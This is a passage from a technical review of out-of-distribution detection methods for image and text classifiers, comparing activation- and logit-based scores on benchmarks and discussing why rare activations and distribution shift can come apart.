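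x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ log S_T(x)).

Here S_T is the maximum softmax probability at temperature T, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input, and ε is a small step. ODIN then scores x̃ instead of x. The shift helps because it tends to raise confidence more for ID inputs than for OOD ones.

When the temperature T is large and there are K classes, the maximum probability is close to (1/K) × [1 + (l_max − l̄)/T], where l_max is the top logit and l̄ is the mean logit. ODIN therefore ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the mean, whereas the ordinary softmax depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits.

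The energy score uses the overall size of the logits:

S(x) = log Σ exp(l_c).

Adding 10 to every logit raises the energy score by 10 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 6, 3 and 1 give an energy score of 6.05, while 16, 13 and 11 give 16.05, and both sets give "dog" a probability of 95%. The log of the maximum softmax probability equals the top logit minus the energy score, so any amount added to every logit cancels out. The energy score therefore reflects the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removes. This level is useful if the network produces larger logits for familiar inputs, but an OOD input that strongly activates the wrong neurons can also produce large logits.

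### Distance to the nearest training images

The nearest-neighbour detector divides each activation vector from the penultimate layer by its length, so that only its direction matters. It then finds the distance r from the new input's vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors, and uses −r as the score.

Ranking inputs by this distance is the same as ranking them by an estimate of surprisal. If k training vectors lie within a distance r in a d-dimensional space, the density there is roughly proportional to k/rᵈ. The surprisal is then d log r plus a constant, so it rises with r. This baseline is therefore already a per-input version of a layer's joint entropy, and unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it doesn't assume that activations follow a normal distribution. Its main weakness is that the rescaling gives activations that point in the same direction, such as (2, 2) and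 (5, 5), the same score.

### Features and outputs together

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the logits with a measure of how far the activations depart from their usual pattern. It works as follows:

1. Find the directions in which the training images' activations vary most.
2. For a new input, remove the part of the activation vector that lies along those directions. What remains is the residual.
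3. Multiply the residual's length by a constant α to get a "virtual logit" l₀. The constant makes the average virtual logit on training images equal to their average top logit.
4. Add l₀ to the real logits as if it were one more class, and compute its softmax probability, exp(l₀) / [exp(l₀) + Σ exp(l_c)]. A high value suggests an OOD input.

With logits of 6, 3 and 1, a virtual logit of 2 gives the virtual class a probability of 1.7%, and a virtual logit of 8 gives it 87%. The log odds of the virtual class equal the virtual logit l₀, which is the scaled residual, minus the energy score, so ViM ranks inputs by this difference.

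The residual roughly measures how far an input breaks the usual dependence between neurons. For the two neurons with a correlation of 0.9, the main direction of variation is the one in which both activations rise together. The residual of (2, −2) has a length of 2.83, while (2, 2) and (5, 5) lie along the main direction and have no residual. Like pointwise mutual information (PMI), the residual fails to flag (5, 5), so ViM can catch that input only through the logits.

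### Altered activations

ReAct caps every activation in the penultimate layer at c, replacing aᵢ with min(aᵢ, c), and then computes the energy score. If c is 2, activations of 1, 1, 1 and 9 become 1, 1, 1 and 2. A surprisal score would count the 9 as evidence that the input is OOD. ReAct instead reduces it, on the assumption that OOD inputs get high energy scores from a few abnormally large activations. If so, capping these activations lowers the scores of OOD inputs more than those of ID inputs.

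ASH sets most of an input's activations to zero and keeps only the largest. Its most successful version, ASH-S, also multiplies the remaining activations by exp(Q/Q_top), where Q is the sum of all the activations before pruning and Q_top is the sum of those it keeps. SCALE applies the same kind of factor to all the activations without pruning any. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) explain in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the work on SCALE showed ASH is effective because of the scaling, not the pruning.

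The factor depends on how evenly the input's activity is spread across neurons. In a layer with four neurons where Q_top covers only the largest activation, activations of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 2 bits and give a ratio of 4 and a factor of about 55. Activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0 have zero entropy and give a ratio of 1 and a factor of about 2.7. SCALE therefore contains a measure very similar to spread entropy, and it treats an even spread as a sign of an ID input. The method of Wan and colleagues treats sharp peaks as a sign of an ID image, but those peaks are across positions within a channel rather than across neurons, so the two methods don't conflict.

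Zöngür and colleagues introduced ActSub, which is based on the fact that much of what a classifier's activations contain doesn't affect its logits. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 activations in its penultimate layer and only 1,000 logits, so the activations can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit.

Zöngür and colleagues use a singular value decomposition of the final layer's weights to sort all directions by how strongly they affect the logits. They then split each activation vector into a "decisive" part and an "insignificant" part, choosing the split so that the two parts have nearly equal average lengths on training images. Each part gets its own score:

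- For the insignificant part, the score is −log(1 − s), where s is the average cosine similarity to the most similar vectors in a random tenth of the training set.
- For the decisive part, the score is the energy after applying SCALE, ASH-S or ReAct.

The final score is the product of the two, with an exponent on the first that sets its weight. On ImageNet, the similarity score alone gave these AUROCs:

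| Part of the activations used | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| All | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Insignificant | 67.5% | 92.7% |

Far-OOD images were easiest to recognise from the part of the activations that the classifier hardly uses. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training aligns activations with the known classes, even for OOD images, but leaves this little-used part mostly unchanged. The result is encouraging for activation scores in general, because it shows that activations contain information about OOD inputs that no score based on the logits could recover. For near-OOD images, however, the little-used part did worst.

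Neuron activation coverage may also miss useful information, because it multiplies each activation by its influence on the network's confidence and so gives least weight to the directions that helped most here. Histograms of the activations along those ignored directions would be worth trying.

### Results on CIFAR

The OpenOOD benchmark of Zhang and colleagues makes it possible to compare these detectors on the same networks and test images. Liu and colleagues used it to compare coverage, which averages how common each neuron's state is among training images, with 21 post-hoc detectors. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the networks are ResNet-18s, and each figure is an average over three training runs. The far-OOD sets are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), Textures and the scene photographs of Places365. The near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The figures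 are AUROCs:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-10, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.73% | 77.76% | 88.03% |
| ODIN | 87.96% | 79.28% | 82.87% |
| Energy | 91.21% | 79.77% | 87.58% |
| Nearest neighbour | 92.96% | 82.40% | 90.64% |
| ViM | 93.48% | 81.70% | 88.68% |
| ReAct | 90.42% | 80.39% | 87.11% |
| ASH | 78.49% | 80.58% | 75.27% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.72% | 69.39% | 84.20% |
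| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 92.20% | 82.92% | 89.80% |
| Gram matrices | 71.73% | 73.36% | 58.66% |
| Neuron activation coverage | 94.60% | 86.98% | 90.88% |

Coverage has the highest average in every column. Its lead is 4 percentage points on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it is about 1 point for far-OOD images and only 0.24 points for near-OOD images. The 0.24-point lead is about the size of the variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues give no near-OOD results for networks trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

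Gram matrices, the method that checks pairs of channels most directly, had the lowest averages in the table on CIFAR-10. The separate datasets show why the average is misleading. These are AUROCs for the CIFAR-100 networks:

| Detector | MNIST | SVHN | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.08% | 78.42% | 77.32% | 79.22% |
| Nearest neighbour | 82.36% | 84.15% | 83.66% | 79.43% |
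| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 79.74% | 84.89% | 83.65% | 83.40% |
| Gram matrices | 80.71% | 95.55% | 70.79% | 46.38% |
| Neuron activation coverage | 93.15% | 92.40% | 89.32% | 73.05% |

Gram matrices were the best of all 22 detectors on house numbers but worse than guessing on Places365. The multi-layer Mahalanobis distance varied even more, scoring 98.21% on MNIST and 42.27% on Places365. Coverage also had its worst result on Places365, where 15 of the 21 other detectors beat it, including the maximum softmax probability.

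Liu and colleagues suggest that coverage performs poorly there because the CIFAR-100 network is less accurate than the CIFAR-10 one (77% against 95%), which may make its neurons less stable. But coverage reached 93% on MNIST with the same CIFAR-100 network, so low accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

On CIFAR-100, most of coverage's success came from blocks before the last one. Liu and colleagues associate earlier layers with an image's style and deeper ones with its meaning. Digits and house numbers look very different from CIFAR photographs, while Places365 consists of ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-100, coverage may therefore have mainly detected covariate shift, as Gram matrices and the multi-layer Mahalanobis distance seem to have done. Separate results for each dataset and layer would test this.

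### Results on ImageNet

The far-OOD sets for ImageNet are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. The near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-Hard. Liu and colleagues and Zöngür and colleagues both tested a ResNet-50 on the far sets, and their averages for the maximum softmax probability, energy, ReAct and ViM agree to within 0.01 points, so their results can go in one table. The figures are again AUROCs, averaged over the datasets in each group:

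| Detector | ResNet-50, far | ResNet-50, near | Vision transformer, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.2% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| Energy | 89.5% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.2% | – | 90.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.2% | – | 92.6% |
| ViM | 92.7% | 72.1% | 92.8% |
| ReAct | 93.7% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| ASH | 96.5% | 79.6% | 51.6% |
| SCALE | 96.5% | 81.4% | – |
| ActSub with SCALE | 97.0% | 84.2% | – |
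| Neuron activation coverage | 95.3% | – | 93.2% |

Liu and colleagues report that coverage had the best average over both networks on each of the three far-OOD sets. But an operator uses only one network, and the ranking differs between the two. On the ResNet-50, ASH did better than coverage, even with the slightly lower 95.7% that Liu and colleagues give for it, and the two later methods did better still. On the vision transformer, coverage was narrowly ahead of ViM and the Mahalanobis distance, and ASH was close to chance. A likely reason is that a transformer's final activations can be negative. When positive and negative activations can cancel, the ratio Q/Q_top no longer measures how evenly activity is spread.

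Coverage scored 89.4% on the ResNet-50 with raw activations alone, and this result is more informative about rarity than the overall ranking. The score is almost the same as that of energy, which needs no histograms, and below those of nearest neighbour and ViM. On this network, the rarity of separate activations was therefore no better a signal than a simple function of the logits. Coverage outperformed those baselines only when Liu and colleagues combined rarity with information from the output.

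Near-OOD images are still hard to detect. Even ActSub with SCALE had an FPR95 of 52.6% on them, compared with 14.3% on far-OOD images. ViM did much better than the maximum softmax probability on far-OOD images but worse on near-OOD ones, so a detector's rank on one group is weak evidence of its rank on the other.

### Results for conditional entropy

Yang and colleagues tested EOOD, their conditional entropy of one block's channels given the next block's, against six detectors. Besides ODIN and ReAct, these include TFEM, which pulls extreme features back into a typical range, and LAPS, which refines TFEM by treating each channel separately. The table gives EOOD's averages beside those of the best rival on each metric:

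| Training data and network | EOOD, AUROC | Best rival, AUROC | EOOD, FPR95 | Best rival, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 94.80% | 91.56% (TFEM) | 23.71% | 46.29% (TFEM) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 95.86% | 94.08% (ReAct) | 21.81% | 28.06% (ODIN) |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 84.51% | 80.39% (LAPS) | 43.40% | 72.44% (ODIN) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 87.41% | 84.00% (ODIN) | 45.67% | 58.88% (ODIN) |
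| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 77.31% | 81.53% (TFEM) | 57.65% | 55.37% (TFEM) |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | 82.90% | 81.11% (TFEM) | 59.83% | 63.94% (TFEM) |

EOOD had the best averages on all four CIFAR networks. For CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues write that it cut the FPR95 by 51.95% on VGG-16 and 11.57% on WideResNet-28. The values in their table work out to reductions of 40% and 22% (29 and 13 percentage points), which are also large.

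On ImageNet with VGG-16, four of the six other detectors had a higher AUROC than EOOD. With WideResNet-50, EOOD had the highest average because it did much better on Textures (93.6%, against 86.4% for the next-best detector) and on ImageNet-O (69.7% against 60.6%). It scored below the best detector on both scene datasets, by 6 points on SUN and 9 on Places.

The separate results on CIFAR-100 suggest that EOOD is sensitive to how the images were prepared. Yang and colleagues used two sets of scene photographs from LSUN, one of them a resized variant. With VGG-16, EOOD's AUROC was 94.7% on the resized variant and 68.4% on the other set. With WideResNet-28, it was 87.9% on the resized variant and 98.4% on the other set. Both sets show the same kinds of scene, so differences this large probably come from image processing. The order reversed between the two networks, so an operator could not predict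 which set would give the higher AUROC with a given network.

The comparison also omits the most relevant detectors: nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis distance and ViM. It therefore doesn't show whether the entropy of a block's channels is more informative than a simple distance between activations.

### What makes a comparison fair

Scores measured on different networks are hardly comparable. Zöngür and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.25% for ASH-S with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, while Liu and colleagues report 78.49% for ASH with a ResNet-18 trained on the same data. One of the four OOD sets also differs. Compared with coverage's 94.60%, ASH would seem better if we used the first figure and much worse if we used the second.

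The detectors should also have access to the same layers. Coverage used four blocks of the network, while the nearest-neighbour detector, ViM and ReAct used only the penultimate layer. With the last block alone, coverage falls slightly below ViM on CIFAR-10 and far below every other detector in the table on CIFAR-100. Extra layers don't help every method, since the multi-layer Mahalanobis distance did worse on average than the single-layer one. But we can't tell how much of coverage's lead comes from its histograms without testing the nearest-neighbour detector on the same four blocks.

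Tuning can favour the method with the most settings. Coverage has 12 settings for a ResNet-18, three for each block, while the nearest-neighbour detector mainly needs a value for k. The OOD images for tuning on CIFAR come from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the two near-OOD test sets. Coverage beat the nearest-neighbour detector by 0.42 points on Tiny ImageNet and by 0.05 points on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set that was not used for tuning. These differences are too small to prove anything, but they are in the direction we would expect if tuning had favoured coverage.

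EOOD has an advantage here because Yang and colleagues chose its block using shuffled ID images and no real OOD data. ActSub falls in between, because its rule for splitting the activations uses only training images, but Zöngür and colleagues set the weight between its two scores on a validation set.

Badly tuned baselines can also make a new method look good. In Yang and colleagues' ImageNet results for VGG-16, ReAct has an AUROC of 40.3%, while the energy score has 80.7%. ReAct caps the activations before computing the energy score, so with a high enough cap the two methods are identical, and a properly tuned ReAct should never do much worse than energy.

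The ranking may depend more on the choice of OOD sets than on anything else. Coverage ranks first out of 22 on OpenOOD's far-OOD group for CIFAR-100, but it would rank 16th if the group contained only scenes. If the group contained only house numbers, Gram matrices would rank first. The average weights the four datasets equally, and nothing suggests that the inputs in a real application would have the same mix.

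Coverage takes much less time to prepare than ViM. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues measured about 5 seconds for coverage in the last block and 1,088 seconds for ViM, mainly because coverage's histograms needed only 1,000 training images. Scoring the test images took 40 seconds and 48 seconds respectively. With three blocks, coverage took 70 seconds. Liu and colleagues also point out that coverage doesn't change the classifier's answers, whereas ReAct and ASH can reduce its accuracy if it classifies images from the altered activations. An operator can avoid this by using the original activations for classification.

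### No single detector wins

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores while varying the network, the training method and the distance of the OOD data. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, in three ways and fine-tuned a vision transformer. The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They used CLIP, a separate image model, to group the OOD sets into near, middle and far.

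Their main metric is based on the share of inputs that the detector accepts and the classifier gets wrong, combined over all thresholds. They also compared OOD images only with ID images that the network classified correctly, so that rejecting the network's ordinary mistakes could not improve a detector's result. They tuned the detectors on ID data alone.

| Task | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on the vision transformer |
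|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong answers on ID images | Maximum softmax probability and similar scores | Maximum softmax probability and similar scores |
| Near-OOD | Energy and the top logit | No clear leader |
| Middle | Energy, angle to the class direction, distance to the decision boundary | Reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | Angle to the class direction, distance to the decision boundary, similarity to training images | Residual scores, including ViM, and pNML |

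The reconstruction error measures how badly the usual directions of variation reproduce an activation vector, so it is closely related to ViM's residual. The pNML score estimates how much the prediction could change if the network learned from the new input. On VGG-13, scores based on the outputs therefore did best when the OOD data was more similar to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the activations did best when it was less similar.

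Dividing the OOD data into three groups instead of two changed which scores led. With only near and far groups, eight scores tied for the lead on far-OOD data for the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. With three groups, one reconstruction score led in the middle group and two residual scores led in the far group. Averages over a broad "far" category, such as those for coverage, may hide similar differences.

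Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these patterns to neural collapse. In some trained networks, the activations of each class cluster tightly around their mean, and the class means line up with the weights of the final layer. The angle between an input and its class direction is a sensitive test in these networks because it is close to zero for ID inputs. VGG-13 showed strong alignment and the fine-tuned transformer did not, which may be why different detectors suited them. Networks with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70.

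They then tried to use the measurements to choose detectors for a new network. A model fitted on VGG-13 picked shortlists of about eight scores for ResNet-18 networks, and these came 55% to 80% closer to the best score than the strongest single fixed choice. Much of that gain comes from having a shortlist, since random shortlists of the same size also beat the fixed choice. The predicted shortlists came about 36% closer to the best score than the random ones on near and middle data, and 65% closer on far data. On 47 ImageNet models, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones.

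The comparison doesn't include coverage, EOOD or Gram matrices, so we don't know how they would rank. It includes the Mahalanobis distance, which rarely came first. A version that first divides each activation vector by its length beat the ordinary one in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 but seldom reached the top group. On ImageNet, however, that version was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, compared with 6% for the ordinary one. For some networks, including the overall strength of the activations evidently makes the distance a worse detector, yet a score based on each neuron's surprisal would normally include it.

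### Detectors for text

In an early comparison on text, the best detector depended on the kind of shift. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, used 14 pairs of English datasets to compare a classifier's confidence with the probability that a language model gives to the input text. The language model was better at detecting what they call background shift, a form of covariate shift such as a change of style or source. The classifier's confidence was better at detecting semantic shift. This makes sense because unfamiliar wording lowers a text's probability even if its topic is familiar, while a new topic in familiar wording may not.

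Models that write summaries or translations have no class probabilities, so recent detectors for them often use the activations. Each token has its own activation vector, and the usual approach averages these vectors before computing a Mahalanobis distance. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging can hide an anomaly. In its toy example, each text has two tokens and each token has two features. ID texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate them.

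The toy example is also a case where PMI would detect the OOD texts but separate surprisals would not. In both ID and OOD texts, each feature is near 1 for half of the tokens and near −1 for the other half. But the two features always have the same sign in ID texts and opposite signs in OOD texts. The PMI of the two signs is therefore 1 bit for every ID token and minus infinity for every OOD token, if the detector computes it before averaging.

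AP-OOD addresses the problem by learning which tokens to weight. For each of several learned vectors w, it gives token t, with activation vector z_t, a weight proportional to exp(β w·z_t). It then projects the weighted average of the tokens onto w and compares the result with the same quantity for the whole training set. The squared differences add up to a distance:

d² = Σ [w_j·z̄_j − w_j·μ_j]²,

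where z̄_j is the text's weighted average for the j-th learned vector and μ_j is that of the training set. If β is zero, every token has the same weight, and with as many learned vectors as dimensions the formula reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. Training needs only ID texts and leaves the language model unchanged, so the method is post-hoc.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on a version of the summarisation model PEGASUS trained on BBC news articles. The OOD texts were articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from 38 other news publications (Newsroom), Reddit posts, and casual dialogues. The AUROCs below are for CNN and the Daily Mail, the set closest to the training data, and for the average of all four sets. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal of the words the model generates, and entropy here is also that of the model's output, not of its neurons.

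| Score | Computed from | CNN and Daily Mail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Generated words | 41.7% | 63.8% |
| Entropy | Generated words | 59.8% | 79.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | Average activations for the input | 54.3% | 80.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Average activations for the input | 69.0% | 88.4% |
| AP-OOD | Weighted activations for the input | 97.5% | 98.9% |

A perplexity score worse than guessing means that the model tended to be more certain of its words when summarising the unfamiliar news articles. Hofmann and colleagues mention an earlier observation that a model trained on BBC articles often produced the sentence "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles. This may help explain the result, because a model can be very sure of a stock phrase that has nothing to do with the article.

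Learned weights improved on averaging by about 28 points on CNN and the Daily Mail. This suggests that much of the information about the shift was in the activations of particular tokens. An entropy or PMI score computed on averaged activations would probably lose that information too.

OOD detection was much harder for English-to-French translation. Average AUROCs over eight OOD sets, including legal, medical and religious texts, were 71.0% for the Mahalanobis distance on the input's activations, 72.3% for perplexity and 74.8% for AP-OOD. AP-OOD reached 77.4% when it used the activations for the generated translation, but its FPR95 was still 70%. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity is more competitive here because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries. High perplexity is therefore more likely to indicate unfamiliar text in translation than in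 summarisation, where it may only reflect the number of acceptable summaries.

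## Why unusual activations and out-of-distribution inputs can come apart

Every detector based on rare activations relies on roughly the same argument:

1. OOD inputs produce activations that ID inputs rarely produce.
2. A score can measure how rare an input's activations are.
3. Therefore, an input with a high rarity score is probably OOD.

The benchmark results suggest that the conclusion is often true, but each step can fail for reasons that better tuning would not fix.

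### When the network discards the difference

A classifier trained on Colored MNIST that has learned to use only colour may produce the same activations for a picture of a green shoe as for a green digit. Any score computed from the activations alone would then be the same for both.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that something similar happens when all the training data come from one domain, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. They divide each image into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which show what sort of image it is. The two are independent, and the domain is the same throughout training, so domain features don't help predict the label. They prove that a representation that keeps as little information as possible, while still keeping enough to predict the label, has zero mutual information with the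 domain features.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee the theorem's result. The theorem assumes that training minimises an information bottleneck objective, which is infinite or nearly useless for a network without added noise. The mutual information is also defined over the training distribution, where the domain never changes, so a value of zero doesn't determine how the neurons will respond to an image from another domain.

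The experiments show a partial collapse. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each of 11 single-domain datasets, holding out a third of the classes as OOD images from the same domain. For images of colon tissue, the OOD images from other domains were digits, house numbers, textures, chest X-rays and four sets of everyday photographs. The figures are FPR95, so lower is better:

| Score | Held-out tissue classes | Other domains |
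|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Energy | 61.0% | 70.7% |
| ReAct | 39.0% | 61.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 40.0% | 13.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40.8% | 12.5% |
| Nearest neighbour in a separate pretrained model | 67.4% | 0.0% |

The energy score was worse at detecting house numbers and everyday photographs than unfamiliar tissue. But the Mahalanobis distance did much better on the same network, so the network's features still contained much information about the domain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the mutual information directly, and that poor detection doesn't prove the information is missing. These results are fairly encouraging for activation scores, since detection suffered mostly in scores computed from the outputs. On photographs of food, however, even the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 52.1%.

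Their remedy is a filter that adds information from another network, DINOv2, an image model pretrained on varied data, which they leave unchanged. The filter rejects an image if its 50th-nearest training image is unusually far away in DINOv2's features, and passes the rest to a detector on the fine-tuned network. With a nearest-neighbour detector, the filter cut the colon network's FPR95 on other domains from 13.2% to 0.2%, but raised it slightly on held-out classes, from 40.0% to 41.5%. The filter was much less effective for photographs of rocks, because a few odd training images, including one of a marble countertop, made the threshold too permissive.

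Another option is to use earlier layers, where the network has discarded less information. Coverage on CIFAR-100 gained most of its accuracy this way. But early layers also respond to many details unrelated to whether an image is OOD, so the useful differences may be harder to find.

### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by researchers at New York University and Capital One, makes a more general objection. Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and output-based detectors measure how unsure the network is about which label to give. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and the researchers argue that no adjustment to the scores can fix this.

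In their simplest experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network reached 95% accuracy, but its training did not require it to distinguish cats from dogs. When they used dogs as the OOD class, the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

They then tried to separate two causes of error in networks trained on ImageNet. To estimate how much error was due to indistinguishable features, they trained a linear classifier to tell ID from OOD images using penultimate-layer features. A real detector couldn't be trained this way, because it has no OOD examples. They treated the gap between this classifier's AUROC and 100% as error that no feature-based detector could remove. Even for a very large DINOv2 model, the gap was over 5 percentage points on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set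 of unfamiliar classes.

The other cause was irrelevant features. When the researchers used OOD images to help choose which directions in the features to keep, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions depended on the OOD dataset. For one vision transformer, keeping the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection on textures and iNaturalist. An operator who doesn't know what the OOD inputs will look like therefore can't know which directions to keep.

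Scores based on the outputs fail differently. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a network can reasonably be unsure of the label even though the image is ID. Output scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Striped textures produced the opposite error. The network was as confident on them as on ID images, and detection was close to chance.

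Adding an "unknown" class did not solve the problem either. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. The network then identified bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

#### A better density can make a worse detector

In the same paper, the researchers fitted a Gaussian to each class of ImageNet features in a ResNet-50, as the Mahalanobis detector does, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. The Gaussians described ID features less and less accurately, but OOD detection steadily improved. So a more accurate estimate of surprisal doesn't necessarily make a better detector.

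Their one-dimensional example shows how a wrong density can detect OOD inputs better than the correct one. Suppose a neuron's ID activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while its OOD activations have mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Surprisal under the true ID density gives an AUROC of about 85.5%. Using a normal density centred far to the left of zero raises the AUROC to about 92.1%. This wrong density ranks activations from low to high, which is ideal here because OOD activations are higher on average. The correct density also assigns high surprisal to very low activations, although they are almost always ID.

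What we want to know is the odds that an input with activations a is OOD, which Bayes' rule gives as

P(OOD|a) / P(ID|a) = [p(a|OOD) / p(a|ID)] × [P(OOD) / P(ID)].

Surprisal uses only p(a|ID). In the example, activations of 2 and −2 have equal surprisal, but 2 is about 7 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the ID distribution as under the OOD one. The frequency of OOD inputs also matters, because if they are very rare, most inputs with unusual activations will still be ID.

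#### What defenders can say

The error the researchers call irreducible applies only to linear classifiers on one layer. Suppose ID activations form a round cluster and OOD activations form a ring around it. A linear classifier can do no better than 50%, but distance from the centre separates the two perfectly. Earlier layers may also contain differences that the penultimate layer has lost. The estimate is still informative, but the lowest achievable error could be smaller.

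The practical aim of a detector is often to find inputs on which the network is likely to be wrong. If rare activations predict errors, flagging them is useful whether or not the input is OOD. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a generative model to a classifier's features and found that errors tend to occur where the features have low probability.

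This reply doesn't address dogs that a network confidently mislabels as cats, because the activations they produce look like those produced by cats. The objection is therefore convincing against any claim that activation scores are generally reliable, but less convincing against using them as one imperfect warning among several.

### Rarity depends on the coordinates

Measuring rarity seems straightforward once we have the density of ID activations. But Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even the exact density depends on how we choose to represent the data. If an invertible function f stretches the axis on which we record an activation, the new density is

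p(f(a)) = p(a) / |f′(a)|.

Stretching part of the axis spreads the inputs there more thinly, which lowers their density and raises their surprisal.

Suppose 80% of a neuron's ID activations lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 20% lie evenly between 1 and 2. Now stretch the lower half of the axis by a factor of ten and shift the upper half along without stretching it:

| Original activation | Original density | Original surprisal | New density | New surprisal |
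|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 0.08 | 3.64 bits |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.32 bits | 0.2 | 2.32 bits |

The input that looked more ordinary now looks more unusual than the other, although neither the inputs nor the network has changed and we can recover each original activation exactly.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any strictly positive density, stretching a single coordinate can produce almost any ranking of points by density. Requiring the activations to follow a particular distribution, such as a standard normal, doesn't solve the problem, because in two or more dimensions some continuous, invertible map always leaves the distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of two chosen points.

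Neuron activation coverage may be a practical example. Its steepness setting stretches the middle of each neuron's axis and compresses the ends. At the steepest setting tried on CIFAR-10, the detector was barely better than guessing. In principle, the activations contain the same information at every setting, apart from rounding, but the setting changes which bins they fall into.

#### What happens to PMI

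Pointwise mutual information (PMI) avoids part of this problem because it depends only on each activation's percentile. Stretching each neuron's axis separately divides the joint density and the product of the individual densities by the same factor, so the PMI doesn't change.

PMI does change when we mix neurons. Take the two neurons with a correlation of 0.9, and replace their activations a and b with

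u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

This only rotates the axes. The new coordinates u and v are independent, so the PMI is zero for every input. The input (2, −2), which had a PMI of −35.17 nats in the original coordinates, now has a value of v nearly nine standard deviations from the mean. The surprisal of the pair is 41.01 nats in both coordinate systems. The rotation moves the evidence from the mutual-information term to the entropy term, so how much of an anomaly counts as an unusual combination depends on what we treat as one neuron.

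#### Are the neurons' own coordinates arbitrary?

A defender can reply that nobody picks a neuron's axis at random. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so we usually can't rotate the activations before it without changing what the network computes. We can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and offset by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the network's outputs, but this adds the same 3.3 bits to the neuron's surprisal for every input, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. Le Lan and Dinh also accept that people seldom distort their data in ways designed to mislead a detector.

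This makes extreme reversals unlikely in practice, but the network's coordinates may not be the right ones for finding OOD inputs, because they were learned for classification. Researchers must still choose whether to record activations before or after the ReLU, and whether to use raw values or logarithms.

Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the assumptions explicit by using a ratio of two densities, one for ID data and one for a chosen background. Any invertible change of coordinates, including an invertible mixing of neurons, multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The user then has to specify what the background should look like, and therefore what anomalies to expect.

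Surprisal and PMI both imply a choice of background distribution. Surprisal ranks inputs as a density ratio would if the background were uniform in the chosen coordinates. Pointwise total correlation is the log ratio between the ID density and a background in which each neuron keeps its usual range of activations but varies independently of the others. It would be the ideal score if OOD inputs followed this background distribution. PMI changed under the rotation because mixing the neurons changes which quantities vary independently in the background.

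### Typical inputs are not the most probable ones

Detectors based on surprisal usually flag an input only when its surprisal is high. In high-dimensional spaces, unusually low surprisal can also be a sign that an input is out of distribution.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent neurons, each with normally distributed ID activations, mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The surprisal of an activation vector is

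h(a) = 918.9 + ½ Σ aᵢ² nats.

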